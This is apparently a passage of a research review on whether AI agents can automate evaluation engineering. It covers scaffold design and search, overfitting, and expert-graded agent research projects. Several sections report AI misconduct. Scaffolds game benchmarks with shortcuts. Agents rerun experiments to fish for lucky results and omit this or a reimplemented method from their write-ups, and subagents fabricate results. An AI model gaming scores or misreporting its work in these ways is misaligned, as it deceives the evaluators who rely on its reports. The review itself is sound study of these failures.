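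Most differences between scaffolds are much smaller. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Some pairings of model and scaffold did make a difference. The OpenCode scaffold trailed by eight to nine points with one model, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had hit the output limit. It led a rival by 14 points with another model.

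A model can therefore lose most of its score when its scaffold lacks something it needs, while refining a scaffold that already works may produce no detectable gain. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time, and many of the improvements agents have made to scaffolds are smaller than that.

### Building a scaffold from a specification

RE-Bench judges a scaffold only by how well a model performs with it, but *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the scaffold itself. It gave 19 models a specification combining the features of 12 existing coding scaffolds, along with about 70 lines of skeleton code. Each model had two hours to build a complete scaffold in a container without internet access, and repeated this three times.

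A script then replaced the model inside each finished scaffold and sent fixed replies, while 328 tests checked what the scaffold sent back, which files it changed, what it printed and how it exited. Using a script removes the randomness of a real model and prevents a strong model from compensating for a bad scaffold.

A scaffold can pass such a test for the wrong reason. For example, a scaffold should refuse to follow a link to a file outside its workspace, but one with a broken file reader will also fail to open the file. Ge and colleagues therefore added controls to 130 of the tests. One control checks that the scaffold can read a linked file inside the workspace, and if it can't, the original test counts as failed.

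GPT-6 Astra did best, with 53.05%, and Tencent's Hy3 did worst, with 27.44%. Each new version from Anthropic and OpenAI did better than the last:

| Anthropic model | Tests passed | OpenAI model | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3% | GPT-5.5 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.0% | GPT-6 Astra | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7% | | |

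The AWS study had too few models to show such a trend. Models also improved at machine learning engineering during this period, so the trend is consistent with one underlying skill serving both jobs.

The 53% score is harder to judge because no human engineer attempted the task. Many of the tests also come from bug reports about established scaffolds, so professional products might fail some of them too. The models could submit up to three times, but the check on each submission covered only its form, such as whether the code installed, and they never saw the test results. If they had seen the failures and had another two hours, they would probably have fixed many of them.

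The failures were mostly in unusual situations. Claude Opus 5 passed 80.7% of the tests of ordinary behaviour but only 37.0% of those at the boundaries of the specification, while GPT-6 Astra passed 72.5% and 49.0%. Boundary cases matter a lot to evaluation engineers because a scaffold that mishandles a very long output or an interrupted session may work in every demonstration and then fail on the longest tasks, which makes the model look worse at them than it is.

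### Searching for a better scaffold

Engineers more often improve an existing scaffold than build one from nothing. They run it, read the transcripts, change something and run it again. Agents can now do this without help. In the system that Lin and colleagues call Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), the first scaffold has only one tool, a command line, and each round goes like this:

1. The agent under test attempts every task at least twice with the current scaffold.
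2. The system compares the results with predictions from the previous round and undoes edits that didn't work.
3. A debugging agent reads the transcripts and writes a report on each task, followed by an overview.
4. An editing agent reads the reports and changes the scaffold's files. For each edit, it records the cause of the failure, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
5. The system saves the new version.

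The editing agent can't change the tests, the model or the amount of reasoning, which rules out some easy ways to cheat. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. The best human-designed scaffold tested, OpenAI's Codex, scored 71.9% overall but did better on the 30 hardest tasks. Adding only the new memory to the original scaffold raised the score to 75.3%, adding only the new tools raised it to 73.0%, and adding only the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%.

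The editing agent recorded predictions about the effects of its changes. About a third of the tasks it predicted would improve did so, roughly five times the rate expected from random guessing. But it predicted only 11% of the tasks that got worse, about twice the rate of random guessing. An agent that misses most of the tasks it makes worse has to rerun every task after each edit, which is practical when a program does the grading.

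*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, gets a folder with the code, scores and transcripts of every scaffold tried so far. It decides what to read and writes new scaffolds, and their results go into the same folder. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

When the agent saw only code and scores, its median scaffold for a text classification problem reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding written summaries raised this to 34.9%, while full transcripts raised it to 50.0%. In one search, two early scaffolds did worse than the original. The agent noticed that they shared a change to the prompt, suspected this was hiding the effects of its other changes, and tested those changes separately. A research engineer would call this an ablation, so evaluation engineering and research engineering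 overlap almost completely here.

The gains over human designs vary a lot (all scores in %):

| System and tasks | Best human-designed scaffold | Agent-designed scaffold | Scored on new tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, three text classification datasets | 40.9 | 48.6 | Yes |
| Meta-Harness, nine other classification datasets | 70.2 | 73.1 | Yes |
| Meta-Harness, Terminal-Bench 2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8 | 76.4 | No |
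| Meta-Harness, Terminal-Bench 2 with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5 | 37.6 | No |
| AHE, Terminal-Bench 2 with GPT-5.4 | 71.9 | 77.0 | No |

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the 81.8% score from the public code. The next-best human design scored 75.3%, and Meta-Harness beat it by about one task out of 89.

Both teams searched for a scaffold on the same 89 tasks they used for the final score. Lee and colleagues defend this as standard practice for a benchmark that many teams compete on, and they checked the scaffolds for text copied from particular tasks. But picking the best of many versions on a fixed set of tasks favours versions that scored well by chance. On SWE-bench Verified, Lin and colleagues' scaffold solved 75.6% of tasks, compared with 75.2% for the original. That is a difference of two tasks in 500, though the new scaffold used 12% fewer tokens. They also report gains of 5 to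 10 points with models from three other families. These gains are evidence that the scaffold works with other models, but because they were measured on the same 89 tasks, they don't show that it works on other tasks.

### Better scaffolds or more attempts

A search loop uses a lot of computation, and a team could spend the same amount on simply trying each task several times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two with three models on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2. Each method had a budget of five rounds or five attempts per task. In one condition the agents had to judge their own work, and in the other they could see whether each attempt had passed the tests. The average success rates were (in %):

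| Method | Agent judges its own work | Agent sees test results |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Original scaffold, best of five attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Scaffold from AHE's loop, one attempt | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| AHE's loop, credit for any of five attempts | not reported | 79.0 |

The 82.0% isn't directly comparable with the 69.7%, because the successful attempt was picked using the tests, which a real user usually doesn't have. The 79.0% is a fairer comparison, and repeated attempts still score higher. Wang and colleagues ran a weaker version of AHE, with half as many rounds, fewer attempts per round and no agent looking up public scaffold designs, but the result still suggests that much of the gain from search on these tasks comes from making more attempts. On long games, however, revising the scaffold separately for each game beat repeated refinement with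 the same budget by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games.

The two columns also come close to a comparison FrontierML lacked, between agents with and without a visible grader. AHE's loop raised the average single-attempt score by 2.1 points when the agents could see test results. When they couldn't, it lowered the average by 0.8 points, and GPT-5.4's score fell by 5.6. The models could write code equally well in both conditions, so this supports the view that feedback determines how soon agents can take over a task, but only weakly, because the average difference is about three points and comes from two runs.

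### Fitting the scaffold to the test

A visible score also lets an agent improve the score without improving anything else. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain from a search into parts. If S is the score on the tasks used in the search, then

- extra computation = S(original scaffold with as much computation as the new one) − S(original scaffold)
- overfitting = S(new scaffold) − S(new scaffold without its shortcuts)
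- remainder = S(new scaffold without its shortcuts) − S(original scaffold with as much computation)

Shortcuts, extra computation, and better design together account for the whole gain. For example, Meta-Harness raised one small model's score on software bugs by 27.1 points. About 6 of those points came from shortcuts and about 6 from extra computation, which leaves at most 15 for better design.

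Across 21 searches with a statistically significant gain, overfitting explained 54% of the gain on average and extra computation 14%. Real improvement explained at most the remaining third, because some shortcuts are hard to find or to separate from the rest of the code. In five of the 21 searches, the new scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Two of these were coding searches in which Ding and colleagues had found no overfitting.

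The most extreme case was a benchmark of household chores in a simulated home. The agent was supposed to help a very small model, and its scaffold raised the success rate to 100%. The scaffold was a 503-line program with a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found, and it never called the model. It completed the chores, but its score doesn't measure the model's ability. AHE also gained 48.6 points on a mathematics benchmark with Claude Opus 4.8, and the analysis attributes the entire gain to shortcuts. The same correct answer choice recurred in the benchmark, and several search systems discovered this.

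These shortcuts are easy to recognise in the code, and an agent can do most of this work. In this study, an agent did the analysis and people checked it at two points. A team that lets one agent tune a scaffold could have a second agent look for shortcuts, as long as someone defines what counts as a shortcut. For example, a table of where objects usually are could be cheating or sensible background knowledge, depending on what the evaluation is supposed to measure.

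### Results on held-out tasks

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models improve scaffolds. A model that is good at the tasks could easily look good at improving scaffolds, so the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, always did the tasks, and the models under test only edited its scaffold. They had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve it on 160 visible tasks, and the final score came from 448 held-out tasks.

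Huang and colleagues also needed tasks on which the scaffold makes a difference. They ran 12 scaffolds on 2,329 candidate tasks and calculated how well the scaffolds' scores on each task correlated with their average scores on all the others. They dropped the tasks with no positive correlation and preferred those with the highest. This makes good and bad scaffolds easier to tell apart, but the same scaffold edits would probably raise scores less on ordinary tasks.

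| Who designed the scaffold | Web search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Human engineers | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The best models nearly matched a combination of three specialised human designs. Most of their gain was in web search, where the starting scaffold had no search tool and the models wrote one. Adding the tool was useful engineering, but the need for it was fairly obvious. On general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the human design by only two tasks out of 64, in a single run. Its run cost more than $500, while GLM-5.2 came third for under $40.

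The held-out tasks came from the same five benchmarks as the visible ones, so they could miss some overfitting. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote separate instructions for each of the two office benchmarks, which would help on new tasks from those benchmarks but perhaps not on other office work. The ranking may also be biased, because the top three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, were among the four that had written the scaffolds used to select tasks. The selection could have favoured the kind of scaffold they write, though they may simply be the best. GLM-5.2 came second to last on *Doc2Harness*.

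In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), each model wrote its own scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 and then revised it twice. The model received scores and transcripts from five development games, and 20 other games were held out for testing. The experiment covered nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three runs of each. The revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the held-out games (95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35). On the held-out games, 15 of the 27 scaffolds improved and 12 got worse.

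Part of the problem was that the models always changed the scaffold, even though they could have kept the old version. Each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. If the models had kept whichever version did best on the development games, the held-out gain would have been 4.53 points, and only five scaffolds would have got worse. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test, but it would be very easy to automate, and AHE already includes something similar.

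In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol replaced linked calls to the model with separate calls and limited notes. This cut the cost per game from $31.39 to $7.18, but the held-out score also fell, from 43.95 to 21.99. The model had apparently removed the kind of memory that OpenAI's engineers had added to triple its score.

People have built much better scaffolds for the same games. With Claude Opus 5, the models' final scaffolds averaged 39.95 on the held-out games, while Tycho, a scaffold developed under human direction, scored 100 on every public game. Tycho's developers used all the public games when choosing its strategy, so some of this difference may be due to their overfitting to those games. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, had much less room to improve because it scores 99.9% with ARC Prize's simple scaffold. Its own scaffolds scored between 92.6 and 97.6.

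### Knowing when elicitation is finished

METR's 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation describe how people do this work. Evaluators tune an agent on development tasks, run it on separate test tasks and read the failures. They then distinguish real failures from spurious ones, such as a refusal or a badly formatted command, which a modest amount of further work could fix. If many failures are spurious, the evaluators have more elicitation to do. METR also recommends a safety margin, because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

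Agents have done some of these steps:

| Step | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Provide tools and memory | Agents added missing tools, but sometimes removed useful memory |
| Tune on development tasks | Agents did this for many rounds without help, on tasks and graders that people supplied |
| Find the causes of failures | Agents often found real causes, but rarely foresaw what a fix would break |
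| Use more computation | Some search loops did this without instructions |
| Choose a version to keep | A simple rule did better than the agents' own choices on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Look for overfitting | An agent did most of the analysis, and people checked it |
| Decide whether the remaining failures are real | None of these experiments tested this |

The last step is difficult to automate because no score shows when a model has reached its ceiling. When a search stops finding improvements, the model may have reached that ceiling, or the agent may have run out of ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol got a repeatable low score with the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, and the score alone did not reveal that the scaffold was at fault. OpenAI's staff became suspicious because the model did well at other games, and they found the cause by reading its attempts.

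Running a task many times gives some idea of whether a model can solve it at all. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, used up to 128 attempts per task to test whether better scaffolds let a model solve new tasks or only solve the same ones more often. On a legal classification test, a scaffold from Meta-Harness raised a small model's single-attempt score by 25 points, but with 64 attempts per task, the number of tasks solved at least once rose only from 53 to 56 out of 100. An evaluator could therefore have identified most of the tasks the model could solve by running the original scaffold repeatedly, without searching for a better one.

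That doesn't work if the scaffold prevents the model from finding the answer. One question in another test was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold searched for the same question twice and never found the right article in 128 attempts. An agent-designed scaffold used the results of the first search to write the second, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

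On the hard questions in that test, the smaller model did worse with each of the 40 scaffolds from one search than a larger model did with the original scaffold. Kim and colleagues may have found the limit of what the smaller model can do. But the same agent wrote all 40 scaffolds, and it could have missed the same improvement every time.

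## Whole research projects checked by experts

In the scaffold experiments, people still had to decide whether to believe a result. Three projects in 2026 left that decision to the agents too. The agents received a research question or an ordinary office assignment and did everything from the plan to the write-up, without a finished grader for the work as a whole. Experts then checked their work.

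### Two questions from unpublished papers

Some developers have tested AI systems that do research by submitting the systems' papers to conferences. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why an acceptance proves little. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and rerunning the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

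Kirgis and colleagues instead ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a NeurIPS submission that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. They then asked one of the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same problem, to grade the agent's answer as a conference submission.

Researchers at UK AISI and their collaborators contributed one of the questions, which concerned a language model's persona, meaning its fairly stable habits of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether a persona breaks down into separate traits that someone can measure and adjust by changing the model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets. It had to produce a method for shifting a trait, evidence on whether traits combine independently, and a test on at least one behaviour it had not trained for. This is alignment research because a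 model's persona affects how prone it is to reward hacking or taking unapproved actions.

The other question came from a group that included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto. It concerned models such as TabPFN, which make predictions about a table from some labelled rows, with no further training. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from those rows. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped, but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The agent had no correct answers for the new data, and its method had to exploit something particular to this kind of model.

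The alarm is close to a grader that works without an answer key, and the persona project's other results depended on a valid measure of each trait. But neither project involved building sandboxes or writing tasks for agents, so they cover only part of evaluation engineering.

The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the open-source agent that UK AISI had used in its sandbox test. Each had $3,000 of model credit, rented GPUs, a virtual machine and access to the open web. Each could send drafts to a second AI agent that saw only the paper and a review form, and to three outside AI reviewing services. The organisers stepped in to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

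Nguyen and David Africa of UK AISI gave the papers these scores:

| Criterion | Persona project | Alarm project |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

### Good engineering, bad papers

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. When four rented machines kept crashing and restarting, the agent on the alarm project traced the fault to a missing system directory. When a repeat of its experiment on another model later seemed to reverse its main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Before the runs, nine of the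 11 collaborators who answered a question about likely failures had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but this happened only with the OpenClaw bug.

The research itself went wrong early. On the persona project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured each one mainly by counting how many of the model's words appeared on a list for that trait. Africa pointed out that this may be circular. If an engineer trains a model on cheerful text and counts cheerful words, the score can rise because the model has picked up some vocabulary. The coding assistants in the AWS study, which ran on older and weaker models, made much the same mistake when they graded a trip planner by matching action words.

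On the alarm project, the agent tried six approaches and dismissed all of them within 14 hours. It then changed the goal and argued that signals from inside the model offer no advantage in detecting harmful changes. Nguyen called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that nothing could work. The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's outputs. The probability that this alarm ranks a randomly chosen harmful change above a harmless one was 0.76 for artificial changes to the data and 0.60 for real ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The paper's main text and appendix described different mechanisms for the alarm, so Nguyen couldn't tell which one it used, but both mechanisms already existed in earlier work.

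Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to criticism, failure to backtrack from dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions.

The agents' response to criticism is the most revealing of these for evaluation work. Their own AI reviewer turned down every draft over 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. For instance, it asked how a fixed list of words could measure verbosity rather than topic. The agent could have built a better measure, but both agents tended to respond to serious objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa found the persona paper so hedged that it was hard to see what the agent had done. The AI reviews also mixed fatal flaws with small ones, and the agents seem to have given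 them similar weight. One of the outside services was more lenient than the rest, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

It isn't clear how good the AI reviewer was. It rejected two bad papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. Running it on the two human papers would be easy and would tell us more. If it can recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts as a training signal, which would give open-ended research some of the automatic feedback it now lacks.

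Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected it again. They also forgot rules they had acknowledged at the start. Both papers ran over NeurIPS's nine-page limit, and the conference can reject a paper unread for that.

### How far the result generalises

A different scaffold or model might have done better, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. The new agent found and used a real dataset in which the data had changed, which the first agent had mostly failed to do. Otherwise the outcome was similar, with experiments that were too small and no new contribution. Its budgeting mistake was the opposite of the first agent's. It spent the whole $3,000 in a little over two days, mostly on trying out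 hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing when nearly 100 hours remained.

Reasoning effort did affect the quality of the papers. In pilot runs with reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the graders. After the pilots, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold to prevent the same failures. It had the logs and the documentation, but it gave too much weight to a single example and rewrote rules throughout without fixing the main problems. This attempt at elicitation had no score to optimise, and it went much worse than the scaffold searches that had one.

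Two papers are a very small sample, and both required creative research rather than the incremental work that takes up much of a research engineer's week. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and are coauthors of the study. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. I doubt that bias explains the scores, because another expert could easily check the specific complaints against the papers, such as the hand-picked traits and the contradictory description of the alarm. A more lenient reviewer might have scored the papers a point or so higher but still rejected them.

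The comparison with people is less direct than it looks, because the original researchers worked for months and used far more computing time, and nobody gave a human researcher the same six days. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have contributed to the alarm project's exaggerated negative result. More time alone probably wouldn't have helped much, since the agents did not use all the time they had.

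### A new training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, as Owen and Bye describe it, has a clearer measure of success. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a post-training method that beats a strong existing one, with 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

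On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after a similar amount of training time and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

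The write-ups gave a better impression than this. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good results, which produces an apparent gain by chance alone. If repeated runs of one method have scores with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above the method's true average, and the best of ten about 1.5 points above it, even if the method is useless. In the transcript, Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model), but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left out its own reruns. Both agents also described their mechanisms at length without making clear that these did little or were not new.

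A rule like Prime Intellect's eight-run average in the optimizer speedrun can stop this trick by making it useless to pick the luckiest run, but someone has to anticipate the trick first.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out during Epoch's project, and both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, without disclosing this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, abandoned it after several bad results, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, even though getting a known method to work is supposed to be the part of research engineering that agents do well. A lack of ideas therefore can't be the whole explanation for the shortfall.

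This is only one invention, and a different one might have been easier to rediscover. Fable 5's result is also hard to interpret, because Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits would not have affected all its research equally. It closed most of the gap to the human record in the optimizer speedrun, where it could combine published tricks to reach a fixed target.

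InnovationEval suggests that feedback alone does not determine what agents can do. The agents had a clear score to improve and still failed, so a clear score is not enough when the task requires a new method. Having a score also meant that the agents could inflate it.

### Ordinary work at an evaluation organisation

Epoch's tests on its own work come closer to an evaluator's job than either of these, because Epoch runs benchmarks, reviews other people's and publishes research on AI trends. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to agents, which failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test of this kind, the Epoch Automation Reports.

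The 11 tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart explain that each of the six models got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff graded the work against a rubric of requirements that they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely give the task to the model.

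Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its house style, Fable 5.1 put so much information into the chart that it was hard to read, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one.

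Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. A draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements can still save time, but how much depends on whether its faults are visible. Anyone can see that a chart is cluttered, and a designer can fix it in an hour or two. A wrong conclusion in a tidy research report takes more work to correct, because the reader has to redo part of the analysis to find it.

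### The token budget that was too low

GPT-6 Astra made such an error when it ran a pilot experiment, a small trial to see whether a larger study is worth doing. The experiment tested other models, so Astra was doing an evaluation engineer's job. Astra had to set a token budget for each attempt. Reasoning models use part of this budget before they start to answer, and if they use all of it, the attempt ends without an answer.

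Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The runs could not support that finding, because they did not show whether a model that ran out of tokens was close to a solution.

Missing answers can change a score substantially. Suppose that out of every 100 runs, 47 give a right answer, 31 give a wrong one and 22 give none. (Only the 22 is Astra's figure.) Counting the empty runs as failures gives a success rate of 47%. Leaving them out gives 47/78, or 60%. If all of them would have succeeded with a larger budget, the rate would be 69%. The results are compatible with any rate from 47% to 69%, a range as wide as the share of missing answers. Repeating the experiment ten times with the same budget would shrink the error bars but not this range.

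Leaving out the empty runs also introduces a bias. Hard problems tend to need more reasoning, so a low budget cuts off more attempts at hard problems than at easy ones. The 60% would then apply to an easier set of tasks than the evaluator meant to use.

A low budget can also rank models in the wrong order. Say one model would solve 70% of the tasks, but it reasons at such length that the budget cuts off 40% of its runs. Another would solve 55% and has only 5% of its runs cut off. If the cuts fall at random, the better model scores 42% and the worse one 52%. Someone who used these scores to decide which model needs stricter safeguards would pick the wrong one.

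Preventing this takes very little code. The software that calls a model usually records whether it stopped on its own or hit the limit, so a script can count the two cases before anyone looks at the scores. The engineer would then read a few of the empty runs, raise the limit and repeat them. Sometimes the limit is deliberately tight because the evaluation measures what a model can do within a fixed budget, and then an empty answer is a real result. Hong and colleagues attribute Astra's empty answers to a flaw in the setup.

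Astra could certainly have written that script. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that it scored 164 on Epoch's index of software engineering ability, just behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. It was also the best of 19 models at building a scaffold from a specification. Its experiment ran without crashing, and its arithmetic was presumably correct. But when more than a fifth of the runs came back empty, it did not identify its own setup as a possible cause.

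Human evaluators make the same kind of mistake. UK AISI found that its usual caps on computation had been affecting its measurements, and ARC-AGI-3's official scaffold gave models low scores because it discarded their reasoning. In both cases, though, people eventually became suspicious and looked for the cause. A written instruction to count truncated runs would probably have prevented Astra's error, much as the written skills in the AWS study prevented several others. Such instructions work for errors someone has seen before, but evaluation engineers also have to notice new ones.

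### Skill, judgment and honesty

The three projects used different models and tasks, but the agents' work broke down at similar points:

| Step | Shadow evaluations | InnovationEval | Epoch's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code and run it | Completed without help, apart from one bug | Ran the training, but never fully reproduced the known method | Among the strongest areas for the leading models |
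| Propose ideas | Similar to the authors' own first ideas | Mostly existing methods | Promising directions |
| Design the experiment | Small, hand-picked or artificial data | Repeated runs that tested nothing new | Token budget too low |
| Interpret the result | Took a few failures as proof of impossibility | Counted luck as improvement | Took a setup error for a finding |
| Report it | Candid but hard to read | Overstated gains and novelty | Stated the wrong finding as a key result |

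Some of these failures, such as forgetting a page limit after several days or failing to reproduce a method from its paper, show a lack of skill in a narrow sense, and better memory and more training on long tasks could well fix them. The word list, the artificial data and the token budget are failures of judgment, because the agents could have written better versions. On the persona project, the AI reviewer had even told the agent what was wrong with its measure. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the underlying cause, which some see as a lack of creativity and others as faulty reasoning or a failure to revise the first conclusion.

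Dishonesty is a different problem, because a dishonest agent leaves something it knows out of its report. The InnovationEval transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Epoch can't say how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but the reports misled readers either way. Astra's mistake with the token budget seems to have been sincere, since it described the empty runs openly but misunderstood them. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code from the shadow evaluations and found no significant reward hacking. Subagents in those evaluations made up or misrepresented results five times, and each time the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught the error before the final draft.

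GPT-5.6 Sol behaved quite differently in the two research studies. On the alarm project, it wrote down its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. In InnovationEval, it reran experiments hoping for a better result by chance and didn't disclose this. The obvious difference between the studies is that InnovationEval had a number to beat, while on the alarm project a reviewer read the whole paper. This evidence is only suggestive, because there was one run of each and the instructions differed. If the pattern holds, adding a measurable target to evaluation work would make agents more productive but their reports less trustworthy.

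These results weaken the argument for a shared schedule by undermining its premise that the jobs consist of "coding and experimentation", which treats agents as improving equally fast at coding and at experimentation. Agents have become very good at running experiments but are much less reliable at choosing an informative one and interpreting its result. Both jobs require these skills, and agents did badly at them in a training project as well as in an evaluation. The results therefore don't show that evaluation engineering will lag behind machine learning research engineering. Agents may not be able to do either job until they improve at designing experiments and interpreting the results.

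Evaluation probably has to wait longer, because its errors are harder to notice. Someone who acts on an evaluation's result may never learn that a fifth of the runs were cut off.

### How quickly this could change

The strongest objection to all three studies is that models are improving so fast that tests of this kind go out of date within months. The shadow evaluations used neither Claude Opus 5 nor Fable 5, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat them with both. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and think models now score far better on work like InnovationEval's than they would have a year ago. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 174 on Epoch's general capabilities index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe that score as a record and higher than the earlier trend predicted.

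Epoch also now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work. Its test originally included this task, but Epoch removed it because Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart in one attempt most of the time. Removing tasks once a model can do them makes progress look slower than it is. If Epoch had kept the chart task and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average would have been about 68% instead of 65%.

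Making a basic chart is very different from running a pilot experiment. Whoever makes the chart can see at once whether it is right, and Epoch has plenty of examples of the charts it wants. So far, the task that has moved from people to AI is the kind we would expect if AI does better at tasks with clear feedback.

Epoch ran the test again in November on six models, including two newer ones. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, while OpenAI's did not change. Two Claude models also reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models still reused existing ideas,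 relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may not check their own work reliably.

Average scores may be a poor guide to when models will be able to take over the next task. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65%, the model meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% it does so 14% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Real requirements are not independent, and models may improve last on the hardest ones, which seems likely for designing an informative experiment. But an organisation could see several generations of models fail its standard, and then find within a few months that it can hand over much of the work.

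## Experiments in automating alignment research

The persona project in the shadow evaluations was alignment research, and the expert who reviewed the agent's paper rejected it. Agents have done much better at alignment research when people gave them a score to raise. The main evidence comes from two 2026 studies linked to the Anthropic Fellows Program. Both test the last step of the argument for a shared schedule, that AI will automate empirical alignment research at the same time as machine learning engineering.

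### Learning from a weaker teacher

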